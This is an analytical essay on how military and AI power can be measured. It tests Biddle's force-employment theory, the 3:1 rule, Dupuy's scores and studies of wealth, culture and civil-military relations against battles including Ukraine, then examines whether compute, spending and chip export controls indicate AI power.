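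One of Biddle's predictions was that the range of loss ratios would widen over the century. Suppose that, early in the century, skilled armies had a loss ratio of 0.5 against unskilled ones, and unskilled armies had a ratio of 2 against skilled ones. Later in the century, the ratios might be 0.1 and 10. The typical result would be the same, but the range would be much wider. Theories that say a period's weapons favour attack or defence instead predict a shift in the typical result. Biddle also used an army's nationality as a stand-in for its skill, to test whether it helped explain results after accounting for numbers and technology.

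The tests mostly supported his theory and contradicted most of the predictions he drew from older theories. That is encouraging, but the data are weak. The main dataset covers 381 battles from only 18 of the twentieth century's 46 interstate wars, and 85 percent of the battles involve the United States, Germany or Israel. Nationality is also a poor stand-in for tactics. Israeli and Egyptian armies differed in training and education as well as in how they used cover, so any of these might explain a difference in their results.

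The most direct test was a computer experiment. On 26 February 1991, American armoured troops destroyed a much larger Iraqi force at 73 Easting, in the desert. Analysts later reconstructed the battle in great detail, and Biddle reran it in a combat simulation called Janus, changing one thing at a time. The simulated Americans lost 2 armoured vehicles in the battle as it was fought, and an average of 48.3 when he corrected only the Iraqis' tactical mistakes.

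Correcting only one mistake made little difference, because American forces could still use their weapons to exploit the others. He also reran the battle without some of the American advantages, such as thermal sights, which detect heat through darkness and dust. The Iraqi mistakes then had different consequences, as his theory predicts.

The experiment compares the same two forces with and without a single change, which is impossible with historical battles. An index such as CINC would give Iraq the same score in both versions, since it has the same tanks and soldiers. However, the result depends on Janus's assumptions about how hard a hidden tank is to find. If those are wrong, 48.3 is wrong too, though it would take a very large error to bring it back to 2.

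### The three-to-one rule

Many soldiers instead rely on a rule of thumb that an attacker needs three times as many troops as the defender to win. The Dupuy Institute found that the rule also exists in three versions about losses, and that they disagree. At three attackers to one defender, they imply:

| Version of the rule | Attackers lost for each defender lost |
|---|---|
| US Army manual, 1958 | 0.33 |
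| US Army manual, 1967 (tanks only) | 1 |
| RAND, 1992 (prepared defences) | 3 |

In RAND's version of the 3:1 rule, both sides lose the same proportion of their troops. Lanchester's model gives that result when each defender is nine times as effective as each attacker, so anyone who uses the rule is assuming that a prepared position gives defenders that advantage.

The institute compared all three versions with 243 battles from 1600 to 1900 and 628 engagements from 1904 to 1991, and none fitted. In each group, only one case came close to the point where RAND's version predicts that the two sides' losses will be in proportion. The pattern was also much the same before and after 1900, which counts against Lanchester's argument that concentrating troops brings a greater advantage in modern war.

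This isn't quite a fair test of RAND's version, which applies only to prepared defences in mixed terrain, because the institute pooled every kind of battle. Generals also choose how many troops to send. If they outnumber the defenders three to one at strong positions but only match them at weak ones, large forces will seem to help little even if they help a great deal. The institute thinks troop numbers affect who wins, which in turn affects casualties. That is plausible, and it would make the direct link between numbers and casualties hard to see.

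The rule mattered in the 1980s because analysts used it to judge whether NATO could stop a Soviet invasion of West Germany. The political scientist John Mearsheimer relied on it to argue that the Soviets could not win quickly. The analyst Joshua Epstein replied with evidence from the American military historian Trevor Dupuy, who had found no historical support for the rule. Both sides assumed the answer mattered for defence budgets, but neither could settle the question by counting divisions.

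### Dupuy's combat effectiveness values

Dupuy, a retired army colonel, tried to quantify skill. As Taylor (1997) explains in *Scoring Weapons And Aggregation In Trevor Dupuy’s Combat Models*, Dupuy scored each weapon for its lethality and added up the scores for each side, adjusting for factors such as terrain. He limited how much some weapons could add, so that a force with hundreds of anti-tank guns would not get full credit for them against an enemy with few tanks. He then adjusted the total for circumstances such as surprise and whether the force was attacking or defending.

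The result is a ratio of the two sides' combat power. Dupuy compared it with how the battle went, which he scored by whether each side achieved its mission, its casualties and the ground gained. These are close to Biddle's yardsticks, except that Biddle uses time instead of the mission. The difference between the expected and actual results gave him the combat effectiveness value:

combat effectiveness value = actual result ratio / expected power ratio

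Suppose an attacker's weapons, numbers and terrain give it 1.5 times the defender's power, but it performs as if it had only 1.2 times. The attacker's relative combat effectiveness is then 1.2 / 1.5 = 0.8, and the defender's is 1 / 0.8 = 1.25. Dupuy estimated that German troops in the Second World War were about 20 percent more effective than the British and Americans they fought, so 10,000 Germans would have been worth about 12,000 of their opponents.

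Like Carroll and Kenkel's DOE scores, these values come from past results, so they can help predict other battles but can't explain the ones they came from. Each value also combines everything the formula leaves out, including morale, leadership, supplies and errors in the weapon scores, so a general can't use it to identify what to improve.

Taylor also warns against borrowing only parts of the method. Several American military models forecast casualties using curves derived from historical data, but they scored weapons by a different method from the one used to derive the curves, so the scores and the curves were on different scales.

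Dupuy's multiplier also can't easily represent what Biddle found at 73 Easting. With a fixed multiplier, good tactics would improve a force by, say, 20 percent whatever weapons the enemy had, but in Biddle's account tactics matter more as weapons become more lethal. In his 2005 review of *Military Power*, Richard Kugler describes force employment as playing as big a role as numbers and technology, but if the three multiply one another's effects, no fixed share of the result can be credited to any one of them.

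### Battles, wars and circular evidence

In a *Journal of Strategic Studies* roundtable on Biddle's book, Horowitz and Rosen (2005) praised it in *Evolution or Revolution?* as a major contribution and complained that political scientists often use power as a central concept but make little effort to understand its sources. The historian Lawrence Freedman, another contributor, asked in his title whether Biddle had written a theory of battle or a theory of war.

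Owens makes the same point with the German army, which he says historians agree fought battles and campaigns better than its opponents in both world wars. Germany lost both because its enemies had far greater resources and its leaders made bad strategic choices. Biddle accepts that winning wars takes more than military power, but the objection still limits how much his theory can replace resource indices. In a short campaign, skill may outweigh a large difference in population and steel, but in a war that lasts for years the richer side can replace its losses and learn from its mistakes, as the Soviet army did after 1941.

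By 2005, the Israeli military historian Martin van Creveld had long argued that nuclear weapons were making large conventional wars obsolete. If he were right, Biddle's theory would explain a kind of war that governments hardly ever fight. The invasion of Ukraine has made that objection much less convincing than it was then.

*What Determines Military Victory?* (Grauer and Horowitz 2012) examined how far armies had used the modern system in the decisive battles of interstate wars, and found that this helped explain who won. How armies fought is better evidence for the theory than their nationality, because it directly measures the tactics the theory is about.

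Their test also has problems, because they chose the decisive battles knowing how each war ended and recorded only who won. In 1979 China won the battle for Lang Son, near its border with Vietnam, but suffered such heavy losses that it decided not to go on to Hanoi. If only the winner were recorded, the battle would count as a Vietnamese failure, although the Vietnamese did rather well by Biddle's measures.

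Historians look for mistakes in armies that lost and tend to describe a winning army's movements as well coordinated. Researchers who rely on their accounts may therefore also be partly inferring an army's tactics from whether it won, as they can with skill and resolve. The Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016) notes that Biddle himself called the record of earlier predictions based on force employment "poor".

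Someone assessing an army before a war can reduce this risk by measuring things that don't depend on the result. Biddle's formal model uses some of these, such as the depth of a defence, the share of troops in reserve and the speed of an attack. An analyst could estimate depth and reserves from satellite photographs, and speed from exercises. Judging whether lieutenants will take the initiative under fire is much harder, and an army that does well in exercises may not do so in battle.

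Biddle also wrote that his theory would be out of date if sensors and weapons could reliably find and destroy troops on any terrain, because cover, concealment and dispersion would no longer protect them. In 2004 he saw no sign of this happening soon. Armies that have since fought under constant watch from drones are the obvious place to look for it.

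## Why do some armies use their forces better than others?

Biddle's theory describes what a skilled army does, but not why some armies can do it when others with similar weapons can't. Researchers who want to explain the difference first need a measure of skill, and most use the loss-exchange ratio. An army that has 500 casualties and inflicts 2,000 has a ratio of 0.25, and its opponent has a ratio of 4. (Some analysts divide the other way round, so that a higher number is better.)

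Averaging these ratios directly is misleading. The average of 0.25 and 4 is about 2.1, as if the two armies together had lost about twice as many soldiers as they actually did. Researchers therefore average the ratios' logarithms instead. The logarithms of 0.25 and 4 are equal and opposite, so they average to zero, which corresponds to a ratio of 1.

### Problems with counting losses

Most data on wars give each country's total casualties but don't record who inflicted them. Israel fought Egypt, Jordan and Syria in 1967, so its total doesn't show how well Jordan's army did against it. In *Measuring Military Effectiveness*, Cochran and Long (2017) dealt with this by collecting casualty figures battle by battle for wars with more than two combatants between 1816 and 1990.

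The most lopsided battle in the data is the British attack on the French fleet at Mers el-Kébir, in Algeria, in July 1940. The British wanted to keep Germany from taking the ships after France surrendered. They killed about 1,300 French sailors and lost two men, a ratio of 0.002. The French were recent allies at anchor in a harbour, so the ratio is a poor guide to how well the British navy fought.

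Earlier studies mostly relied on a set of battles that Trevor Dupuy's organisation compiled for the US Army. When army historians checked eight of those battles in 1984, they judged 67 percent of the entries wrong and another 18 percent questionable. The army made corrections. In *Democracy and Military Effectiveness*, Biddle and Long (2004) removed duplicate battles, checked 33 entries against official histories and corrected six of them.

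Biddle and Long argue that the remaining errors make real patterns harder to find but don't create false ones, as long as the errors are unrelated to the causes under study. But they may be related. An army usually counts its own dead from its records and estimates the enemy's from its soldiers' reports, which tend to be too high. If the compilers had better access to American and Israeli archives than to Japanese and Egyptian ones, the data would make American and Israeli troops look more effective than they were.

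### Democracy, schooling and coups

Between 1816 and 1988, democracies won about 80 percent of their wars and autocracies 43 percent, according to a 1992 study by David Lake. Democracies might choose easier wars, or they might fight better. Biddle and Long tested the second explanation on 223 twentieth-century battles. They measured schooling by years of education per person, and relations between soldiers and politicians by whether one side had had more coups in the five years before the war. They used each country's main religion as a stand-in for culture.

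| What the model includes | Share of variation in loss ratios explained | Effect of a more democratic attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy, troop numbers, weapons | 4% | Fewer losses |
| The same, plus schooling and coups | 8% | No clear effect |
| The same, plus culture | 42% | More losses |

In the full model, attackers from better-educated countries lost fewer soldiers for each enemy casualty, and attackers from countries with more coups lost more. Outnumbering the defender made no clear difference in any of the models. Democracy itself seemed to make armies worse, although it would help them indirectly if it leads to better schools and fewer coups. Cochran and Long repeated other scholars' analyses of democracy and victory using their own casualty data, and found that democracy had no clear effect on loss ratios.

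The jump from 8 to 42 percent is less impressive than it looks, because one of the two most important culture variables covers only American battles against Japan and North Korea between 1943 and 1951, and the other covers only Israel's battles against Arab armies. Religion might have mattered in those battles, but so might anything else those countries had in common. Biddle and Long acknowledge this and call culture a promising candidate. Explaining Israeli success with a variable for Israel is close to the exercise fallacy, since the variable mostly records that Israel won.

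### Is it mostly wealth?

In *Economic Development and Military Effectiveness*, Beckley (2010) argued that these studies had left out an obvious explanation, economic development. Rich countries build more reliable equipment and can afford to let soldiers practise with it. The engines of Soviet T-62 tanks reportedly wore out after 500 hours or less, so the army kept its weapons in storage and brought them out for exercises once or twice a year. A poor country can buy modern tanks but may lack the mechanics and spare parts to keep them running.

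Beckley added income per person to Biddle and Long's data. Richer attackers did much better, while schooling and culture no longer made a clear difference. Democracy's harmful effect doubled, and coups still mattered. He got the same basic result when he measured development by energy use or steel production per person, and when he used a separate set of two-country wars.

If he is right, analysts can estimate skill from published government figures. But adding income raised the share of variation explained only from 42 to 46 percent. Income mainly explained the same variation that the religion variables had, because the United States was much richer than Japan and North Korea, and Israel was richer than most of its opponents. A few rivalries dominate these data, so it is hard to separate the effect of income from the effects of Israel's other characteristics.

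Fowler (2016), in *Culture and Military Effectiveness*, reused the same data and again credited culture. Instead of religion, he used traits such as planning, risk aversion and deference to the group, taken from a survey of 62 societies. He reports that four of these traits explain more of the variation in relative casualties than material or institutional factors alone. However, the survey dates from the 1990s and the battles ended in 1982, so Fowler has to assume that national habits changed little between the battles and the survey. Researchers have now used the same few hundred battles to support both wealth and culture as explanations, and more analysis of them is unlikely to settle the matter.

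### Rulers who fear their own armies

Wealth also changes too slowly to explain why one country's army can improve greatly within a few years. Caitlin Talmadge's *The Dictator's Army* (2015) argues that much depends on which threat a ruler fears most. A ruler who fears a coup promotes loyal officers over able ones, restricts large exercises, divides command between rival organisations and discourages officers from talking to each other. These measures make a coup harder to organise, but they also make it harder to coordinate tanks, artillery and infantry.

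Counting coups, as Biddle and Long did, can miss this completely. Saddam Hussein controlled his officers so tightly that nobody overthrew him, and by that measure Iraq's soldiers and politicians had harmonious relations in 1980. But Iraq invaded Iran that year and did badly. After Iran captured the al-Faw peninsula in 1986, Saddam gave commanders more freedom and let his best units rehearse large attacks. Iraq retook al-Faw in less than two days in April 1988. The new methods were not the only reason, since Iran was exhausted by then and Iraq used poison gas, but Iraq's culture and level of schooling had hardly changed.

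Talmadge also compares North and South Vietnam, which had been one country until 1954. South Vietnam's president, Ngo Dinh Diem, feared his generals and had told them to avoid casualties. At Ap Bac in January 1963, well over a thousand of his troops, with American helicopters and armoured vehicles, attacked about 350 guerrillas. About 80 South Vietnamese soldiers and three Americans died, compared with 18 guerrillas, or about 4.6 deaths for each guerrilla killed.

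She and Vipin Narang later tested the idea on a larger set of wars in *Civil-military Pathologies and Defeat in War*. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Healthy Civilian-Military Affairs*, they found that armies with a larger role in internal affairs were more likely to be defeated. An army that a government uses against its own citizens spends less time preparing for foreign wars, though such governments may also have other weaknesses that contribute to defeat.

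### Unequal treatment within the ranks

Jason Lyall's *Divided Armies* (2020) looks at how a state treats the ethnic groups from which it recruits soldiers. He scores each group 0 if the state treats it as equal, 0.5 if it discriminates against the group and 1 if it has used violence against it. He then weights each score by the group's share of the army:

inequality = sum of (group's share of the army × its treatment score)

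Suppose 70 percent of an army's soldiers belong to favoured groups, 20 percent face discrimination and 10 percent come from a group that the state has recently attacked. The army's inequality score is (0.70 × 0) + (0.20 × 0.5) + (0.10 × 1) = 0.20.

Lyall compared about 250 conventional wars since 1800. Armies whose soldiers came from more unequally treated groups had worse loss ratios and more desertion and defection, and were more likely to post units behind their own troops to shoot those who fled. Lyall's explanation, which fits well with Biddle's theory, is that soldiers from mistreated groups have less reason to fight for the state, and their officers don't trust them out of sight. The army therefore keeps them in tight formations, which are easy to supervise but also easy to hit.

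Lyall and Beckley explain the Battle of Omdurman differently. In that battle, in 1898, a British-led army killed about 11,000 Sudanese and lost 49 men. Beckley attributes the result to the machine guns and rifles that a rich economy could supply. Lyall points out that the Sudanese state had beaten British-backed armies in the 1880s, before a new ruler turned on some of the groups that had helped win those victories. This unequal treatment might explain why the Sudanese army had become worse, but it is hard to believe that any army could have crossed open ground against those guns.

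### Can analysts count skill in advance?

Baldwin wanted analysts to treat skill as a resource and estimate it before a contest. The studies above make this look possible, because analysts can learn before a war about a country's income, promotion rules and treatment of minorities. But Beckley's model left more than half the variation unexplained even in the battles he used to build it, and it would almost certainly do worse at forecasting new ones. Baldwin could reasonably reply that a rough estimate of skill is better than assuming all armies are equally skilled.

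Armies can also measure behaviour directly. *Using the National Training Center Instrumentation System to Aid Simulation-Based Acquisition* (Cady, 2018) calculates how fast units moved, how widely they spread out and how often they hit their targets from records of the US Army's mock battles, where lasers stand in for gunfire. When Cady put these figures into a combat simulation in place of its standard ones, the ratio of losses changed significantly. These figures are close to the data required for Biddle's theory, but Cady tested the method only for company-sized armoured and mechanised units, and no government will give such records to its rivals.

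### Ukraine in February 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine tested both the resource counts and the theories of skill. These are rounded figures for 2021:

| | Russia | Ukraine | Russia ÷ Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 144 million | 41 million | 3.5 |
| Active troops | 900,000 | 200,000 | 4.5 |
| GDP | $1.8 trillion | $0.2 trillion | 9 |
| Military spending | $66 billion | $6 billion | 11 |
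| GDP × GDP per person | | | 23 |

Shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine, American news organisations reported that General Mark Milley, the most senior US officer, had told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours, with 15,000 Ukrainian and 4,000 Russian deaths. That implies a loss ratio of about 0.27 Russian deaths per Ukrainian death.

Russia sent fewer than 200,000 troops, so its overall advantage in numbers was smaller than the table suggests. But it concentrated them, and a 2022 study for RUSI, a London defence think tank, estimated that Russians outnumbered Ukrainians twelve to one north of Kyiv. Russian armoured columns drove along a few roads without enough infantry to protect them, and many soldiers learned only hours beforehand that they were going to war. Russia withdrew from the north in about five weeks. It held roughly a quarter of Ukraine in March 2022 and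 less than a fifth by November.

Beckley's proxy did worst, since it gave Russia the largest advantage. His theory of skill also wrongly predicted a Russian advantage. Russians were about two and a half times as rich as Ukrainians, and on his 2010 estimates a Russian attack should have had a loss ratio at least a third lower than an attack by a country no richer than Ukraine. His best defence is that Ukraine soon had weapons, training and intelligence from countries much richer than Russia. That helps explain the later fighting better than the first weeks, when Ukraine relied mostly on old Soviet equipment.

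Biddle and Long's variables would have been little help, because Russia and Ukraine had similar schooling, the same main religion and no recent coups. Talmadge's argument fits better, because Vladimir Putin had created a separate National Guard in 2016 under his former bodyguard, and Russia had no single commander for the invasion until April 2022. Lyall's argument partly fits. Britain's defence ministry said in November 2022 that Russia had probably begun using units to stop its own soldiers retreating. Men from poor regions with large minorities, such as Tuva and Buryatia, have also died at unusually high rates. Poverty might explain those rates as well as prejudice, since the army pays well by local standards.

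Russia's larger population mattered little in the first five weeks of the war in Ukraine, but it has mattered a good deal since. Beckley quotes an old Finnish saying that each Finnish soldier is worth ten Russians, but "what happens when the eleventh Russian shows up?" In January 2026, Seth Jones and Riley McCabe of CSIS estimated that Russia had suffered nearly 1.2 million casualties and Ukraine 500,000 to 600,000, a ratio of 2 or slightly more. Both governments hide their losses, so these figures are rough. On these estimates, Russia's casualties equaled about 0.8 percent of its pre-war population and Ukraine's 1.2 to 1.5 percent. Russia would have to suffer more than 3.5 casualties for each Ukrainian one to lose a larger share of its population than Ukraine.

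### Have drones overturned Biddle's theory?

In *Back in the Trenches* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2023), Biddle argued that force employment still explained the fighting in Ukraine. Both sides had drones, satellites and precision weapons throughout the war, but results varied greatly. In September 2022 the Ukrainians broke through near Kharkiv, where the Russian line was thin and had few reserves. In the summer of 2023 they attacked deep, prepared defences in the south and gained only a few kilometres. Biddle also argued that tank losses were high but not unprecedented, since the German army lost more tanks in 1943 than it had at the start of that year.

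He wrote this before small explosive drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera, became the main weapon at the front. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI estimated in February 2025 that drones accounted for 60 to 70 percent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. They also found that 60 to 80 percent of these small drones never reached their targets, and that most hits on armoured vehicles failed to destroy them. The drones worked best with artillery and mines, a new form of combined arms.

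As Biddle would expect, soldiers have responded by moving in groups of two or three, often in fog, and living underground. Dispersal and concealment, which are part of the modern system, have become more important, and an army that ignores them suffers even more than before. The modern system also involves concentrating troops for a breakthrough, which has become harder because drones can watch and attack vehicles many kilometres behind the front. Biddle said that a reliably lethal weapon would make his theory out of date. A single drone doesn't meet that standard because it usually misses, but thousands of them may come close on open ground.

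Jones and McCabe found that Russia's main offensives since early 2024 had advanced between 15 and 70 metres a day, compared with about 70 for the British and French at the Somme in 1916. This slow progress doesn't settle the argument, because Biddle would expect it when poorly trained troops attack a deep defence, with or without drones.

Attacks on thinly held ground are better evidence. In August 2024, Ukrainian brigades massed in secret, jammed Russian drones and took several hundred square kilometres of Russia's Kursk region within about two weeks. A year later, Russian infantry slipped between scattered Ukrainian posts near Dobropillia and got more than 10 km behind them in a few days. Both attacks succeeded at first because the defence was shallow, as Biddle's theory predicts, but neither side could keep its gains. Ukrainian reserves cut off many of the Russians near Dobropillia, and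 Russian drone crews made the main supply road into Kursk so dangerous that the Ukrainians had to abandon most of the territory in March 2025.

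## Do compute and money show how much AI power a state or company has?

In 2021, Russia had more people, troops and money than Ukraine, but these totals were a poor guide to the first weeks of the war. Most people also measure AI power by counting resources, ranking countries and companies by compute (the processing capacity that trains and runs AI models) or by how much they spend on AI and earn from it.

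Compute and money are power resources. An analyst who treats them as a measure of power has to assume that more chips produce better models, that better models get more use, and that wider use gives the supplier influence over others.

Even if each of these links is fairly strong, the whole chain can be weak. If the correlation at each of the three links were 0.8, and nothing else connected chips to influence, the correlation between chips and influence would be 0.8³, or about 0.51. Chips would then account for only about a quarter of the differences in influence (0.51² ≈ 0.26). Causation can also run the other way, since a company with a popular model earns money to buy more chips. Compute and success would then be correlated even if compute did little to cause the success.

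### Who has the chips?

The United States has far more AI compute than China. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), it hosted about 75 percent of the known performance of AI supercomputers in March 2025, and China about 15 percent. China's share seemed to be about 40 percent at the start of 2022, but the data for that period cover so few systems that the figure may be wrong. In *Geopolitics of AI*, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, later estimated from customs records that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China.

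Smuggling makes the Chinese figure uncertain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that chips equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch made one estimate from indictments and press reports of missing chips and another from brokers' sales inside China, then combined them. The biggest unknown is the share of smuggling that investigators detect, which could be anywhere from 10 to 80 percent. The middle estimate is about a third of all China's compute, and the company figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* exclude these smuggled chips.

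Counting chips by country also doesn't show who uses them. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic, which make some of the strongest models, own very little compute and rent it from cloud companies. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that the leading AI developers together used less than half of the world's AI compute. Google and Meta use some of the rest to choose ads and recommend videos, which earns a lot of money but does little for a country's lead in advanced AI.

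The compute totals also count chips with the same peak speed equally. Chinese chips run on software that is buggier and worse documented than Nvidia's, so Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for at least a few more years.

### Do more chips make better models?

In September 2026, the company with the largest AI data centre that Epoch tracked had a clearly weaker model than Anthropic. The data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, belonged to SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models and was called xAI before SpaceX bought it. Artificial Analysis, a company that combines several tests of AI models into one score, gave Grok 4.7 a 46 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a 58.

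But this comparison is poor evidence against compute as a measure of AI power. Anthropic has itself used Colossus 2 since June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, and so has Cursor, the maker of programming software. In January the site had only a quarter of its present compute, so most of its chips may have arrived too late to affect Grok 4.7. The ranking has also changed. By November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranked a site shared by Amazon and Anthropic first, with 1,037 megawatts compared with 946 for Colossus 2. Even that order is uncertain, because one in five of Epoch's estimates is probably off by a factor of more than 1.4.

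A company's total compute is a better measure of its AI power than the compute in its largest building. The table combines the estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) with Artificial Analysis's scores for each company's strongest rated model.

| | Compute used, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | 90% range | Model score, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 53 |
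| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 58 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 46 |

SpaceXAI had the least compute and the lowest score, as a compute measure would predict, but Anthropic scored higher than OpenAI with about a third less compute. Three companies are too few to settle the question. The scores also came about nine months after the compute estimates, and the companies differ in their data, their researchers and how much compute they keep for serving customers. OpenAI, for example, split its compute about evenly between research and customers in 2025. The software around a model can also change its score.

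Comparing two models from one company removes some of these differences. Epoch estimated in 2025 that OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was the better model and came out six months later. Developers had found that extra training after the main stage could improve a model a great deal, and OpenAI could do this extra training faster on a smaller model. But OpenAI's total compute roughly quadrupled that year, and in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments, not final training runs. A developer can therefore use less compute to train a new model and still depend on compute as much as before.

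Better methods can also make up for a model's smaller size. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, a small model with openly published data and code, matches the older Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Its developers achieved this by removing duplicate and low-quality training data. The comparison covers only some tests, but it shows that a model's size is a poor predictor of what it can do.

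A country or company without the most compute can also wait for others to release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In October 2025, Epoch estimated that the best of these trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. The Chinese phone maker Xiaomi says its open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46.3 on the Artificial Analysis index in September 2026, about the same as Grok 4.7 but 12 points below Claude Opus 5.5. More compute probably does help a developer reach a given capability first. A lead of a few months matters more for finding unknown flaws in an enemy's software than for processing insurance claims.

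### Do better models get used more?

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that spreading a technology through the economy matters more to national power than inventing it. General-purpose technologies such as electricity raise productivity in many industries, but only after firms have reorganised around them, which can take decades. He thinks the advantage goes to the country that adopts them most widely, whereas a common view is that a state rises by dominating a new industry and taking most of its profits.

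Before the First World War, for example, German companies made most of the world's synthetic dyes, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. Ding credits American machine tools, which spread through many kinds of manufacturing, and the large number of ordinary engineers who knew how to use them. In the 1980s, Japan led in many kinds of chips and consumer electronics, and many observers expected it to overtake the United States. But computers spread more widely through the American economy, and Japan never overtook it. On this view, an analyst of AI power should count the firms and engineers who can apply AI before counting the leading laboratories.

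Ding's argument rests on a few industrial revolutions, which differed in many other ways. The United States also had far more land, people and coal than Britain. His theory concerns long-term economic strength, so it is a weaker guide to military uses, where one intelligence agency with a strong model may be enough. AI might also spread faster than electric motors did, because a company can use it without rebuilding a factory.

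So far, use has grown faster than measurable results. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, August 2026) reports that 40 percent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on their earnings stayed at 37 percent. This fits Ding's expectation of a long delay, but it would also fit a technology that never adds much to profits. Companies in such surveys also judge their own results, and they may find it hard to separate AI's effect from other changes.

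Revenue measures AI use more directly than compute does, because it comes from customers who chose to pay. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. But a Brazilian hospital that runs a Chinese open-weight model on its own computers may pay the developer nothing, so revenue probably understates how widely people use Chinese models.

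Spending is a worse measure because it counts a cost as a strength. American investment in computing infrastructure for AI reached 1.4 percent of GDP in early 2026, double its earlier share, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If two countries get the same models, the one that spent less has more left for other things, as Beckley's net resources would show. Prices also vary. An eight-chip server with Nvidia's H200 chips cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China by the end of October, three times its price a year earlier, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. A Chinese company paying these prices could have tripled its budget without getting any more servers.

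### What does a national AI index add up?

Some indices combine these resources into one score per country. Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool uses dozens of indicators covering research, investment, talent, infrastructure, government policy and public opinion. It converts each indicator to a scale from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

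It then takes a weighted average, using default weights that users can change. In the 2025 edition, the United States scored about 79, China 37 and India 22.

Stanford's researchers counted 40 notable AI models from American institutions in 2024 and 15 from Chinese ones. If the lowest country had none, China would score 37.5 on that indicator. If the United States then built 80 models and China built 20, China's score would fall to 25 even though it had built more models than before. CINC has a similar problem when a new state joins the international system.

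As with CINC, the weights matter most for countries with similar scores. The nine countries from South Korea in fourth place to France in twelfth were within about two points of each other. A 50-point lead on an indicator with a weight of 5 percent is worth 2.5 points in the total score, enough to separate fourth place from twelfth. The designers' term for the result, "vibrancy", is more accurate than "power" would be, because the score doesn't show which other countries depend on a country's AI.

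### When does use become influence?

As in trade, a supplier's influence depends on whether it can withdraw something that users would find hard to replace. The developer of a popular open-weight model can't take back downloaded copies, so it may have little leverage even with millions of users. A company that runs its model on its own servers can cut users off, but its government may decide whether it does.

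*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a 2026 US government letter that required a licence before any foreign person anywhere could get access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic couldn't sort users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. The government was able to control a company with more than a million H100s' worth of compute, but Americans lost access too. Foreign users lost access regardless of how much their own countries spent on AI. It is less clear whether the letter gave Washington any influence over foreign governments, since it contained no demands on them.

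American controls on chip exports are a better test of influence because they have a named target and a stated aim. To slow China's development of advanced AI, the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to the country since October 2022. A policy-contingency framework would therefore assess both whether companies stop selling these products to China and whether the controls limit what Chinese developers can build.

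The United States has considerable power over chip sellers. Nvidia designed weaker chips to meet each new set of American limits. American restrictions also hold back China's own chipmakers. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese producer, to make less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. A major reason is a shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable fast memory as Huawei in 2026, though the gap should narrow to 11 times by 2028.

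The effect on Chinese models is harder to measure. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) argues that the controls raised costs and uncertainty but Chinese laboratories adapted. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, trained its V3 and R1 models on H800s, one of the chips Nvidia had weakened to comply with the rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies that found no evidence that controls had hindered innovation. The affected firms spent more on research and filed more patents. These increases are weak evidence that the controls failed, because a company that can no longer buy a part has to spend on research just to replace it.

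Some of China's success may also come from evading the controls. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* reports on a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models, suggesting that their developers trained them on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips. If this is right, enforcement has been poor, but Chinese developers also still need American chips, and that need gives the controls their force.

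Dahl's formula requires estimating what would have happened without the controls. In an article that argues for keeping them, the Council on Foreign Relations estimates that three million H200 chips would give China more AI compute than it could make at home until 2028 or 2029. This shows how much China might gain if Washington allowed the sales and Chinese companies could take delivery.

In 2026 Washington allowed many of the sales, but China turned most of the chips away. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption against exporting H200s to China with case-by-case review. Conditions still included a 25 percent tariff and a cap on shipments at half the quantity sold to American customers, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).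 But Beijing was reluctant to rely on American technology and withheld approval for large imports. By November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, according to CNA, while several large Chinese internet companies had received only about 10,000 each.

In 2026, most H200 chips would have stayed out of China whether or not Washington banned them, so a ban would have achieved much less than in 2022, when Beijing was not blocking such imports. The earlier controls kept chips from China, but they probably also helped cause Beijing's change of policy. They showed Chinese officials how dependent their companies were on American chips and gave them a reason to reduce that dependence. Nvidia said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping the licensed chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter. It gave no reason for stopping (The Straits Times, *Nvidia stops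 selling AI chips to China despite US approval*).

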